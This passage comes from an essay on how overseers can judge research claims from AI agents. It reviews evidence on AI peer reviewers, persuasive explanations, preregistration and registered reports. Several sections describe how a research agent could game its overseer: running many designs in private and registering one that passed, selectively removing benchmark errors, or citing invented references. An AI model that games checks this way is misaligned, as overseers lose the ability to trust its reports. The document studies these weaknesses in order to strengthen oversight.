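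Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, obtained much higher rates with stronger models. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, and no copy of a paper contained more than four. Some of the systems could only read. Others could also run code or look up the papers cited. These are the shares of errors that five of the twelve systems found in the astrophysics papers:

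| AI referee | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code (the same model with tools), detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
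| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The systems in the second and third rows use the same model and nearly the same instructions, but Claude Code can run programs. It found more of the numerical and mathematical errors, but no more of the general ones. Skepthical, which the researchers built, always retrieves the cited papers and found far more of the citation errors than any other system. That advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature. GPT-5.5 did best on those papers, finding 81% of all errors. For most systems, the false-positive rate on clean copies was below 10%.

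If every false claim comes with one error of this kind and the referee never raises a false alarm, a review that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − detection rate). For a human referee who finds 29% of errors, the ratio is 1.4, which raises an overseer's belief that the claim is true from 30% to 38%. For Skepthical, which finds 71%, the ratio is 3.4 and belief rises to 59%, well short of the 89% that followed a passed held-out test.

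This supposition is generous because the planted errors were all visible in the manuscript or its references, while eight unreported training methods do not appear in either. If only half of false claims come with a visible error, Skepthical's ratio drops to about 1.5.

Overall verdicts vary even more than error counts. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, three AI reviewers scored the same 253 submissions on a scale of 1 to 6 under the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper presented only the positive results. An overseer who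 picked Gemini as a judge would have accepted far more papers than one who picked GPT-5.

### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation can improve a decision, but only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. On this view, even a clear and faithful account of the AI's reasoning may not help anyone judge whether the answer is right. They think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would account for the many disappointing results.

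Mazes are an exception, because anyone can check a route by tracing it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted less of the wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, but explanations that saved little effort made little difference. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, where explanations also helped, as a sign that the benefit depends on the task.

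The argument also gives a reason to focus on the claims in a research agent's report that are easy to check. The agent in the earlier example wrote that its improvement could not come from shorter answers, because the length barely changed. An overseer who has the saved answers can check their length in a minute by counting words. The agent also wrote that the method teaches the model to notice when its memory of a fact is weak. That claim may be more interesting, but checking it would take a new experiment.

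References are also easy to check. At Agents4Science, an automated system did this without having to judge how well the papers were written. It searched the web for every reference in every submission and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56% of the papers.

But the benefit comes from doing the check. The political conversations were full of checkable claims, and people moved toward the models' positions anyway. Citing a file, a line of code or a saved output in an explanation helps an overseer who opens it, but only makes the explanation more convincing to one who doesn't.

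### From quiz questions to research reports

Most of these experiments used short tasks and readers without specialist knowledge. Most of Marusich and colleagues' participants finished all their decisions within 20 minutes, and Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes per question. Experts with a week and access to the record might resist a bad argument much better. But they might also do worse than quiz takers, who often know the answer already, because reviewers of new research have to work it out. The journal referees were experts, but they read papers written by humans, and nobody varied how well argued those papers were.

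The experiments show that explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers, and roughly by how much in simple settings. But they can't supply the likelihood ratio for a particular agent's reports and a particular team of reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer agents probably argue better for both true and false claims.

A company could measure the ratio itself. It would need perhaps 100 true and 100 false claims from past work, all of which it has since verified as true or false. For AI reviewers, some material already exists. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) contains 713 pairs of papers and planted errors, each of which undermines a key claim. The agent would write the best report it could for every claim. One group of reviewers would judge the claims from the record alone, and another from the record and the report. The company could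 then compare how many true claims and how many false claims each group accepts. With 100 false claims, an acceptance rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 80% from 95%.

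## Preregistration in human science: effects, deviations and evasions

A useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test with a fixed plan and new data, however well someone argues for it. This holds only if the plan settles the choices that matter, the researchers follow it, and they wrote it before they had the results. Human scientists have registered plans for more than two decades, long enough to see how often studies meet these conditions.

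### Who holds the plan and who reads it

A full plan states what the researchers expect to find, what they will measure and how, how many participants they will recruit, whom they will exclude, and which statistical analysis they will use to answer the question. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) set out to compare plans with papers. They accepted only plans that covered most of these points and that a third party held as permanent, public, read-only documents with a date stamp.

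Medical researchers register trials in public databases such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. Psychologists mostly use the Open Science Framework, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, or AsPredicted, a site with a short standard form.

Often nobody checks the plan against the paper. Claesen and colleagues studied articles with a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. To earn the badge, authors stated on a form that a plan existed and where to find it, and nobody reviewed the plan. Readers who wanted to know whether the authors had followed the plan had to compare it with the article themselves.

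Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a registry at the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit whose staff review every plan for a confirmatory study, meaning one that tests a stated hypothesis. They ask about details such as the rules for excluding data and what will count as acceptable evidence. Once they accept a plan, they post it publicly, and the researchers can't change or withdraw it after testing begins. Almost every submission needed revision, which suggests that many plans in unreviewed registries have gaps too.

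### Heart trials before and after 2000

The largest apparent effect of registration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the one measure that decides whether the treatment worked. The 25 trials published in 2000 or later had all been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov beforehand, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

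Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their best outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If they had been free to call that measure primary, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other causes of the drop. Tougher comparisons don't explain it, since 60% of the older trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Selective publication doesn't either, because researchers publish nearly all of the Institute's large trials. Two other changes are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less to add. And the Institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most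 of the earlier ones.

The trials also changed in what they measured, but this doesn't explain the drop. By a count from the paper's tables, about half of the older trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later ones counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. It may be easier to lower a patient's blood pressure than to prevent a heart attack, but even among trials that counted deaths or events, 7 of the 14 older ones showed a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

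The registry fits the timing less well. Maziarz notes that ClinicalTrials.gov initially required few details about a trial's design and nothing about its primary outcome. Yet 11 of the 25 later trials had been published by 2003, and only one of those showed a benefit. Eighteen of the 25 had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so many were probably registered after they had started. The public registry may therefore have mattered less than the figures suggest. The teams may have committed to a primary outcome elsewhere, such as in a protocol agreed with the Institute. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause.

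### Registered and unregistered studies side by side

Wiseman and Watt compared registered and unregistered studies from the same years in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Studies from the Edinburgh registry found significant support for 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals. At least one hypothesis was supported in 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones.

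If psychic abilities don't exist, as most scientists think, all of these significant results are false positives, and parapsychology offers a rare direct estimate of how often a field's methods produce a significant result when there is no effect. For a test with 90% power, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 if the false-positive rate is 46.6%, and 5.6 if the rate is 16%. That is a large improvement, but still far below the ratio of 18 at a 5% rate.

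Wiseman and Watt mention faults that a plan doesn't prevent and that might explain why the figure was 16% and not 5%, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses. Results were also missing for 15 of the 53 confirmatory plans, including five for studies that the researchers had discontinued. The comparison is weakened because researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Watt also helped to found the registry, and the two authors did all the coding.

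A smaller gap appears in research that links brain measurements to psychological traits. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 such studies, of which only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of the preregistered studies, 81% reported at least one significant effect, compared with 97% of the rest. The two groups had similar sample sizes.

In psychology the evidence is less clear. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched each of 193 studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with an unregistered study on a related topic from the same year. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the registered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the registered studies (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant. The two groups did differ in planning. The registered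 studies more often included a calculation of the sample size needed to detect the effect (55% against 23%), and their median sample was larger (216 people against 116).

Larger samples detect real effects more often, so they could have hidden a fall in false positives. But van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference.

In a later summary, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking, but their data leave more room for doubt. The 99% confidence interval for the difference includes a fall in positive results from 68% to about 55%. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. For a registered study, they took the first result that matched each planned hypothesis. An unregistered study has no list of hypotheses, so the researchers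 counted nearly every result in its results section, including minor ones. They think this lowered the share of positive results among unregistered studies, and if so it could have hidden a real difference.

Three earlier comparisons in psychology had found a lower share of positive results in registered work, for example 48% against 66% in one by Toth and colleagues. All three included registered reports. Van den Akker and colleagues left registered reports out, so their study is better evidence of what registration achieves without a journal's advance acceptance.

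In economics, the detail of the plan seems to matter more than the act of registering. Economists can register an experiment with a short entry, and some also write a pre-analysis plan, a longer document that sets out the statistical analysis. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments and looked for signs of p-hacking, such as a surplus of results that only just reach significance. Registered studies as a whole looked no better than unregistered ones, but those with a complete analysis plan showed less p-hacking. Their explanation, quoted by Maziarz, is that a sufficiently detailed plan limits how far a researcher can change the analysis after seeing whether the result is significant.

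This fits the other findings fairly well. The Edinburgh registry, where staff press researchers for details, shows a large difference, while the badges in psychology, which required no review, show none. Wiseman and Watt suggest that this kind of scrutiny makes a registry work. But parapsychologists and psychologists differ in many other ways, and nobody has randomly assigned researchers to strict or lax registries.

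### Comparing papers with their plans

Preregistration can't be expected to do much if researchers don't follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues started with all 23 articles that had earned the preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which contained 38 plans. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final version and seven because basic details were missing, most often the statistical analysis.

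Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed the plan in every respect and one disclosed all its changes. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose. So for only 3 of the original 38 studies could a reader confirm that the authors had either kept to the plan or reported every change. Most of the changes affected three parts of the study:

| Part of the study | No change | All changes disclosed | Undisclosed change |
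|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some of the changes were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported it. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they hadn't mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because everyone does it. Other changes could matter a great deal. Fourteen studies included analyses that weren't in the plan, and only three of these disclosed all of them. Seven used a different statistical model from the one planned, and four of those disclosed it. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether any of these changes altered a conclusion, and they don't treat the changes as evidence of p-hacking.

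These were early studies from one journal, when preregistration was new to psychology, but later work found much the same. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, examined studies of electrical activity in the brain, including some registered reports. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, 15 of 92 published papers kept fully to the plan, and on average a paper matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks busy researchers don't make it a priority to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and doesn't suspect fraud.

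Those 92 papers came from 385 registrations. The other 293 had not yet led to a published paper. Some of those studies were presumably still under way, while in others the researchers may have found nothing and moved on. An outsider usually can't tell which. The overseer of a research agent faces the same problem when the agent registers twenty plans and reports on one.

In the largest comparison of preregistered plans with the resulting papers, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 psychology studies. They found frequent undisclosed changes, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria, and no improvement over time. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies in which adherence improved between 2017 and 2020, though 65% of them still had undisclosed changes.

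Medicine has had registries for longer and enforces registration more strictly, but Wiseman and Watt report that the published primary outcome still differs from the registered one in about a third of registered trials.

If researchers change a preregistered plan without disclosing it, readers can be worse off than if there had been no plan. The test's false-positive rate could be anywhere between 5% and 100%, as it could without preregistration, but readers see the preregistration badge and assume it is 5%.

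### Plans too vague to break

A preregistered plan that allows almost anything is easy to follow. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, in *Preregistration revolution* (2017), give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the most relevant. If the outcomes are independent and the treatment does nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one outcome reaches significance, and the researcher can truthfully say that the prediction came first.

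Vague plans also inflate the adherence figures. When a plan named some possible predictors for a statistical model without specifying the model, and the paper then reported a specific one, Claesen and colleagues counted this as no change because the two were compatible. In the review of gambling studies, reviewers couldn't determine adherence for about 40% of the items they scored because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked enough detail.

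Maziarz quotes Wicherts and colleagues' description of the ideal plan, which covers every step from hypothesis to final report, leaves only one way to interpret each step, and rules out any further steps. Few plans come close, partly because researchers want to keep their options open and partly because they can't register choices they don't know they are making. Maziarz describes a study by Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who observed medical researchers at work on a registered trial in the Netherlands and found that they made some decisions without considering that there were alternatives.

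Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 plans written on an open-ended form with 53 written on a structured form that had detailed instructions. The structured plans restricted researcher degrees of freedom more, though neither form eliminated them. A randomly chosen structured plan would be stricter than a randomly chosen open-ended one about three times out of four, counting ties as half. An independent reviewer had also checked the structured plans for completeness, so the improvement may have come as much from the reviewer as from the form.

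Van den Akker and colleagues likewise found, in their 300 studies, that more comprehensive forms usually led to plans that someone else could carry out. Plans written with AsPredicted's form did especially badly in the study. Uri Simonsohn, one of AsPredicted's creators, argues in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique* (2024) that a confound affects the comparison, and points out that the comparison relies on coders' subjective judgements of how informative each plan was. The dispute matters more for choosing between forms than for the basic finding, since several other groups also found plans that lacked important details.

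*It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a published psychology paper whose preregistered plan was too vague to be useful. The authors either didn't follow the plan or didn't report the planned analysis, and the paper never disclosed that its statistical evidence came from an unplanned one. The post criticizes the unplanned analysis because it had little justification and readers couldn't tell it was unplanned, but doesn't object to further analysis after the data are in.

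### A paper on rigour that misreported its own plan

An unchecked claim of preregistration can spread through the literature, as a case from 2023 shows. John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 16 new findings from studies that used preregistration and other rigorous practices. When they tried to replicate the findings, 86% of the effects held up, and they presented this as evidence that such practices lead to replicable results. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, cites the figure as a sign that preregistration, along with other practices, can drastically increase the replication rate.

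The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked for a preregistered plan for the central claim and couldn't find one. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023), another post on Gelman's blog, reports that the registered documents described many calculations at length but did not mention any comparison between rigorous practices and replicability, or specify how the researchers would measure replicability.

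In September 2024, the journal's editors retracted the paper. Their reasons included the false statement about preregistration and the fact that people who already knew the data had chosen the measures and analyses. The authors agreed that the statement was wrong but disputed the other concerns. The journal's referees had accepted a paper about preregistration without noticing that the plan it linked to didn't cover its main analysis. The retraction doesn't show that rigorous practices don't work.

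### Changes that improve a study

Lakens, whose defence of preregistration rests on the idea of a severe test, argues that some deviations from the plan make a study's conclusions more valid. As Maziarz summarises the argument, researchers may discover a mistake in the plan, encounter something unforeseen during data collection, or find that the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Keeping to the plan would then mean knowingly running a bad analysis. Willroth and Atherton (2024) add requests from journal reviewers to these reasons and propose a standard way to report changes.

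Suppose 30 of the 500 reference answers in the invented study of false answers turn out to be wrong. Dropping those questions gives a better test. But if the agent looks for errors only among the questions its new model got wrong, it will remove errors that hurt the new model and miss errors that hurt the old one. The justification, that the reference answers were wrong, is true however the agent found them, but the fairness of the comparison depends on how it searched.

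One safeguard when researchers change a registered analysis is to report the results of both the planned and the changed versions. Van den Akker and colleagues did this in their comparison of 193 pairs. They realised after registering that they should leave out hypotheses that predicted no effect, so they changed the analysis, disclosed the change, and reported both results, which were almost identical. When the results differ, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the change.

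In reply to the disappointing comparisons, Lakens also argues that it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias as long as deviations are common and many plans are vague. This is a reasonable point about method, since we learn little about a drug by studying people who don't take it. But an overseer who relies on preregistration as people practise it has to deal with these flaws, and would have to enforce specific plans and adherence to them.

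### Registering late and choosing the design first

A date stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain day, but not that the plan came before the results. Many of the heart trials from before 2000 now appear in ClinicalTrials.gov because someone registered them after publication. Anyone can spot those entries by comparing the dates, but it is much harder to spot a plan registered after the researchers had seen the data and before they published. Claesen and colleagues had intended to record whether each plan came before or after data collection, based on what the authors said, but gave up because it wasn't feasible. They recommend that authors state when data collection started, which would help, though readers would still have to take the authors' word for it.

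In pre-hacking, the researcher registers a favourable design in advance and follows it faithfully, so there is no need for a false date. Maziarz describes how this could work. A drug company that knows which patients respond best can register a trial that enrols only those patients. A researcher testing a drug with noticeable side effects can register a comparison with a sugar pill instead of an active placebo that mimics them, so that patients who notice the side effects expect to get better. A statistician who suspects that a few extreme cases show the largest effect can register a method that gives extreme cases more weight.

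Researchers can choose among many ways to process their data. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error-Related Negativity* reviews research on a brain signal that follows mistakes and reports that 202 studies used 163 different combinations of the main data-preparation steps. Maziarz also cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who estimated that differences in study design change results about as much as differences in analysis do.

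Maziarz is mainly concerned with whole fields. If twenty teams register the same study of a treatment that does nothing, about one will get a false positive, and readers who see all twenty plans can allow for that. But journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, so each team has a reason to register a slightly different design, and the field ends up with many careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other.

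Maziarz argues from incentives and offers little direct evidence that researchers choose designs for this reason. Some of the examples are less serious problems than they sound. A trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit can give a true answer about those patients, and the error comes from applying it to everyone else. Human researchers also usually have to guess which design will succeed. The guess may be well informed, but they would have to run the study to check it.

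### When a study takes minutes

Some of these weaknesses should shrink when AI agents do the research. An agent can write a plan as detailed as the overseer wants, or register the analysis code itself. The overseer can then run the registered code on the data and check whether it produces the reported number, which takes far less work than comparing two prose documents. Abandoned plans could multiply, because writing one takes an agent almost no effort, but the overseer can count them if the agent has to register everything in one place.

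Late registration and pre-hacking are much easier for AI agents than for human researchers. ALLHAT, one of the heart trials, was first funded in 1993 and reported in 2002, so nobody could have run it twenty times in private to find the best design. An agent whose study takes ten minutes can run twenty versions in under four hours, then register the best one and present the completed run as a test of the plan.

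The overseer can stop that by testing the registered plan on new data, because a version that won by luck has only a 5% chance of winning again. New data help less if the design itself is flawed. Suppose the agent's method is useless, but one in five of the designs it might use has a flaw, such as a scoring rule that rewards declining to answer, that lets the method pass 90% of the time. The method passes 5% of the time under each of the other designs. If the agent tries designs in private and registers one that passed, that design has an 82% chance of being flawed, and the registered study will pass on new data about 75% of the time. If a true claim passes 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, the same as the convincing report in the earlier example.

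The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Trying out a design before committing to it is good practice, and selection will favour a flawed design just as it favours a software bug. Even if the plan is complete, its date is genuine and the agent follows it exactly, the overseer can find the problem only by examining the design itself or learning what the agent ran before registering.

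## Registered reports: judging the plan before the results exist

A journal that publishes registered reports examines a study's design before accepting the study. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. With a research agent, the overseer would take the journal's place.

### Two rounds of review

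Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) describe the procedure in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*. In the first stage, researchers send the journal an introduction, a method and a planned analysis. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the study would answer it, whatever the results. If they want a larger sample or a better control group, the researchers can still provide one. Once everyone is satisfied, the editor gives an acceptance in principle, which commits the journal to publishing the study if the researchers carry out the plan competently. Only then do the researchers normally collect their data, or analyse it if it already exists.

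Researchers can still change their plan after a journal accepts it. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) tells them to report every change and to ask the editor before making a substantial one, such as using different equipment, participants or statistical tests. The journal can reject the finished paper over an unapproved change.

In the second stage, the authors add their results and discussion. One widely shared set of rules, *Registered Reports Guidelines*, also requires them to upload their raw data, study materials and laboratory log. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. They can't ask for a different design or reject the paper because it found nothing. The authors may add unplanned analyses as long as they label them as unplanned.

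The first review happens before there are results, so reviewers can't favour a study for an exciting finding, and authors gain more from improving the design. After acceptance in principle, authors won't lose the publication because of a null result, so they have less reason to keep trying analyses until one is significant, or to abandon the study if none is. The limits on the second review prevent referees from objecting to the method only because they dislike the result.

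Merely depositing a plan changes much less. The journal can still reject a null result, so the pressure to find an effect remains. Syed and Frankenhuis also cite evidence that reviewers and editors rarely check a deposited plan. In a registered report, the reviewers have already approved the plan, and publication depends on following it.

Registered reports still leave researchers under some pressure to have their hypotheses supported. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found that papers with more supported hypotheses attracted more citations, both among registered reports and in the standard literature.

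### How often the hypothesis succeeds

If the usual incentives distort research, registered reports should contain more null results than standard articles. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) tested this in psychology by comparing 71 registered reports with 152 standard articles, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. Of the registered reports, 44% supported the first hypothesis they stated, compared with 96% of the standard articles.

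Scheel and colleagues found their standard articles by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and, as O'Mahony points out, did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis.

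*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats in sport and exercise science and is itself a registered report. The team found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis and matched them with 59 standard articles by journal and year.

| Comparison | Registered reports | Standard articles | Supported in registered reports | Supported in standard articles |
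|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 71 | 152 | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses (average per paper) | 170 | 340 | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 10 | 59 | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 10 | 59 | 54% | 79% |

Tsai and colleagues' result for first hypotheses could easily be chance (p = 0.095). The result for all hypotheses is significant (p < 0.001), but the 41 hypotheses from registered reports come from just ten papers. Hypotheses in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so this is probably weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The standard articles also may not be typical of the field. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 1,206 sports-science articles that stated a hypothesis and found a support rate of 55.5%, almost the same as in Tsai and colleagues' registered reports. Such figures depend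 heavily on which journals the researchers sample and how they count.

The 96% success rate that Scheel and colleagues found is suspicious on its own. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses and every study had 90% power, only about 90% of the tests would succeed. Syed and Frankenhuis, who edit registered reports and argue for them, cite a similar figure, 97%, from a 1959 count.

The two rates also help estimate how far to trust a positive result. Suppose registered reports achieve 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. For 44% of their hypotheses to be supported, about 46% must be true. If the same share is true in standard articles, those articles must report support for at least 93% of their false hypotheses. A supporting result in a standard article would then be at most 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, compared with 18 times in a registered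 report.

### Other explanations for the gap

That calculation assumes that both formats attract the same kind of hypothesis, but researchers choose the format and may prefer registered reports for certain studies.

Many registered reports are replications, and replications often fail, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Syed and Frankenhuis report that Scheel and colleagues found a similar gap for replications and for original work. A later comparison by Liu and colleagues left out replications and found a much smaller difference, 63% against 86%. Syed and Frankenhuis distrust this comparison because its coders recorded only 89% of the registered reports as preregistered, although all registered reports are preregistered by definition.

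Researchers may also send their riskier ideas to a journal that has promised to publish whatever they find. On the same assumptions about power and false positives, this could explain the entire gap O'Mahony found if 86% of the hypotheses in standard articles were true and only 48% of those in registered reports. It can't explain all of the gap Scheel and colleagues found, because at 90% power the success rate couldn't reach 96% even if every hypothesis were true.

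Alternatively, researchers who choose the format may simply be more careful. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg, Errington and colleagues that partly deals with this possibility. In the study, 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half came from the same journals on similar topics. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random order. They rated eight qualities after reading the introduction and method, seven more after the results, and four after the title and abstract.

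On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for overall quality and for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but slight for novelty, where the true difference could be zero. The Center's researchers acknowledge that the study was not randomised, so an author might have submitted their best-planned project as a registered report and published the others in the usual way. The Center also promotes the format.

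These ratings have another weakness as evidence for an overseer, because they measure how good a paper seems to a reader. Recomputing the results is a check that doesn't depend on that impression. Obels et al. (2020) tried this on 36 registered reports that had shared data and code, and reproduced the main results for 21 (58%). Syed and Frankenhuis say this rate is higher than for standard articles but lower than one would expect.

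### What a randomised trial would need

To separate the effect of registered reports from the effect of choosing to use them, researchers would have to state their hypotheses first and then be randomly assigned to write a registered report or a standard article. Both groups would then start with equally risky hypotheses, on average. Someone would have to follow every study to the end, including the unpublished ones, and repeat a sample from each group on new data to see which group's findings replicate more often.

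If the format lowered the success rate from 96% to 44%, a trial with 11 studies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the format lowered the rate only from 75% to 60%, the trial would need about 150 studies in each group for the same chance.

There is a randomised trial, but it addresses a narrower question. The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes an experiment with users of the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers who want early access to the data must submit a plan. Those who join the trial are randomly assigned to submit either a registered report or an ordinary preregistration.

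The trial therefore can't show how registered reports compare with research without a plan. Participants may abandon their assigned format, which would shrink any difference between the groups. They may also open the data before a journal has accepted their plan, although the Center urges them to check the journal's rules first. The first data were due in late 2023. The Center for Open Science's *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research* (2025) counts 128 new preregistrations after the survey's second release but gives no results from the trial.

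The Center for Open Science is also testing a smaller version of the idea. When referees ask for new data or analyses, some authors, picked at random, submit a plan for the extra work and can get an acceptance in principle before doing it. *The Registered Revisions Project* describes its pilot at seven journals. By the end of May 2025, the journals had randomised 24 manuscripts and reached a final decision on five, far too few to show an effect.

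### A persuasive plan

Reviewers at the first stage can't be swayed by an explanation of the results, but they still read an argument for the design, which a language model can also write.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how well experts' opinions of a research idea hold up once someone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas about language models, some from human researchers and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. A further 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10:

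| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every criterion. Afterward, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every criterion. That reversal wasn't statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores had dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The reviewers of the finished papers noticed weaknesses that the first group had missed.

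Reviewers of a registered report decide whether the study would be informative whatever the result. That may be easier than guessing whether an idea will work, which the first group had to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas as well as better arguments for them.

A persuasive plan does more harm by getting a flawed test approved than by getting a useless method tested, which does little harm because the method will still fail a sound test 95% of the time. In the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from 18 to about 4 when one in five false claims were tested with flawed designs. If first-stage reviewers reject half of the flawed designs and none of the sound ones, the ratio rises to about 6. Rejecting nine out of ten flawed designs would raise it to about 13.

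Review also doesn't guarantee a clear hypothesis. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly, but on average about two thirds were clearly identifiable in both formats. In later work that O'Mahony cites, Scheel found that many hypotheses in registered reports were too vague to tell how the authors had tested them.

Some flaws appear only once the study is under way. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports preregistered experiments, run by an AI agent, on how well AI auditors find errors in scientific work. To measure false alarms, two of the experiments included reports and datasets meant to be free of errors. Dong examined the flags on these items and found that some pointed to real defects introduced while the items were being made. An evaluator who only counted flags would have blamed the auditor for the evaluator's own mistakes,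 even with a dated plan that everyone had followed.

Second-stage reviewers can miss departures from the plan. Most of the papers Clayson and colleagues checked departed from their plans, though the overall figure doesn't separate registered reports from the other papers. According to The Transmitter, Clayson suggests that journals pick referees who are committed to checking the plan carefully.

### Waiting for the reviewers

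Review before data collection can delay a study by months, which is hard on students and researchers on short contracts. Syed and Frankenhuis reply that not having to submit the finished paper to one journal after another makes up for some of this time. They know of no good data on which format is faster overall, partly because it's hard to choose a fair comparison.

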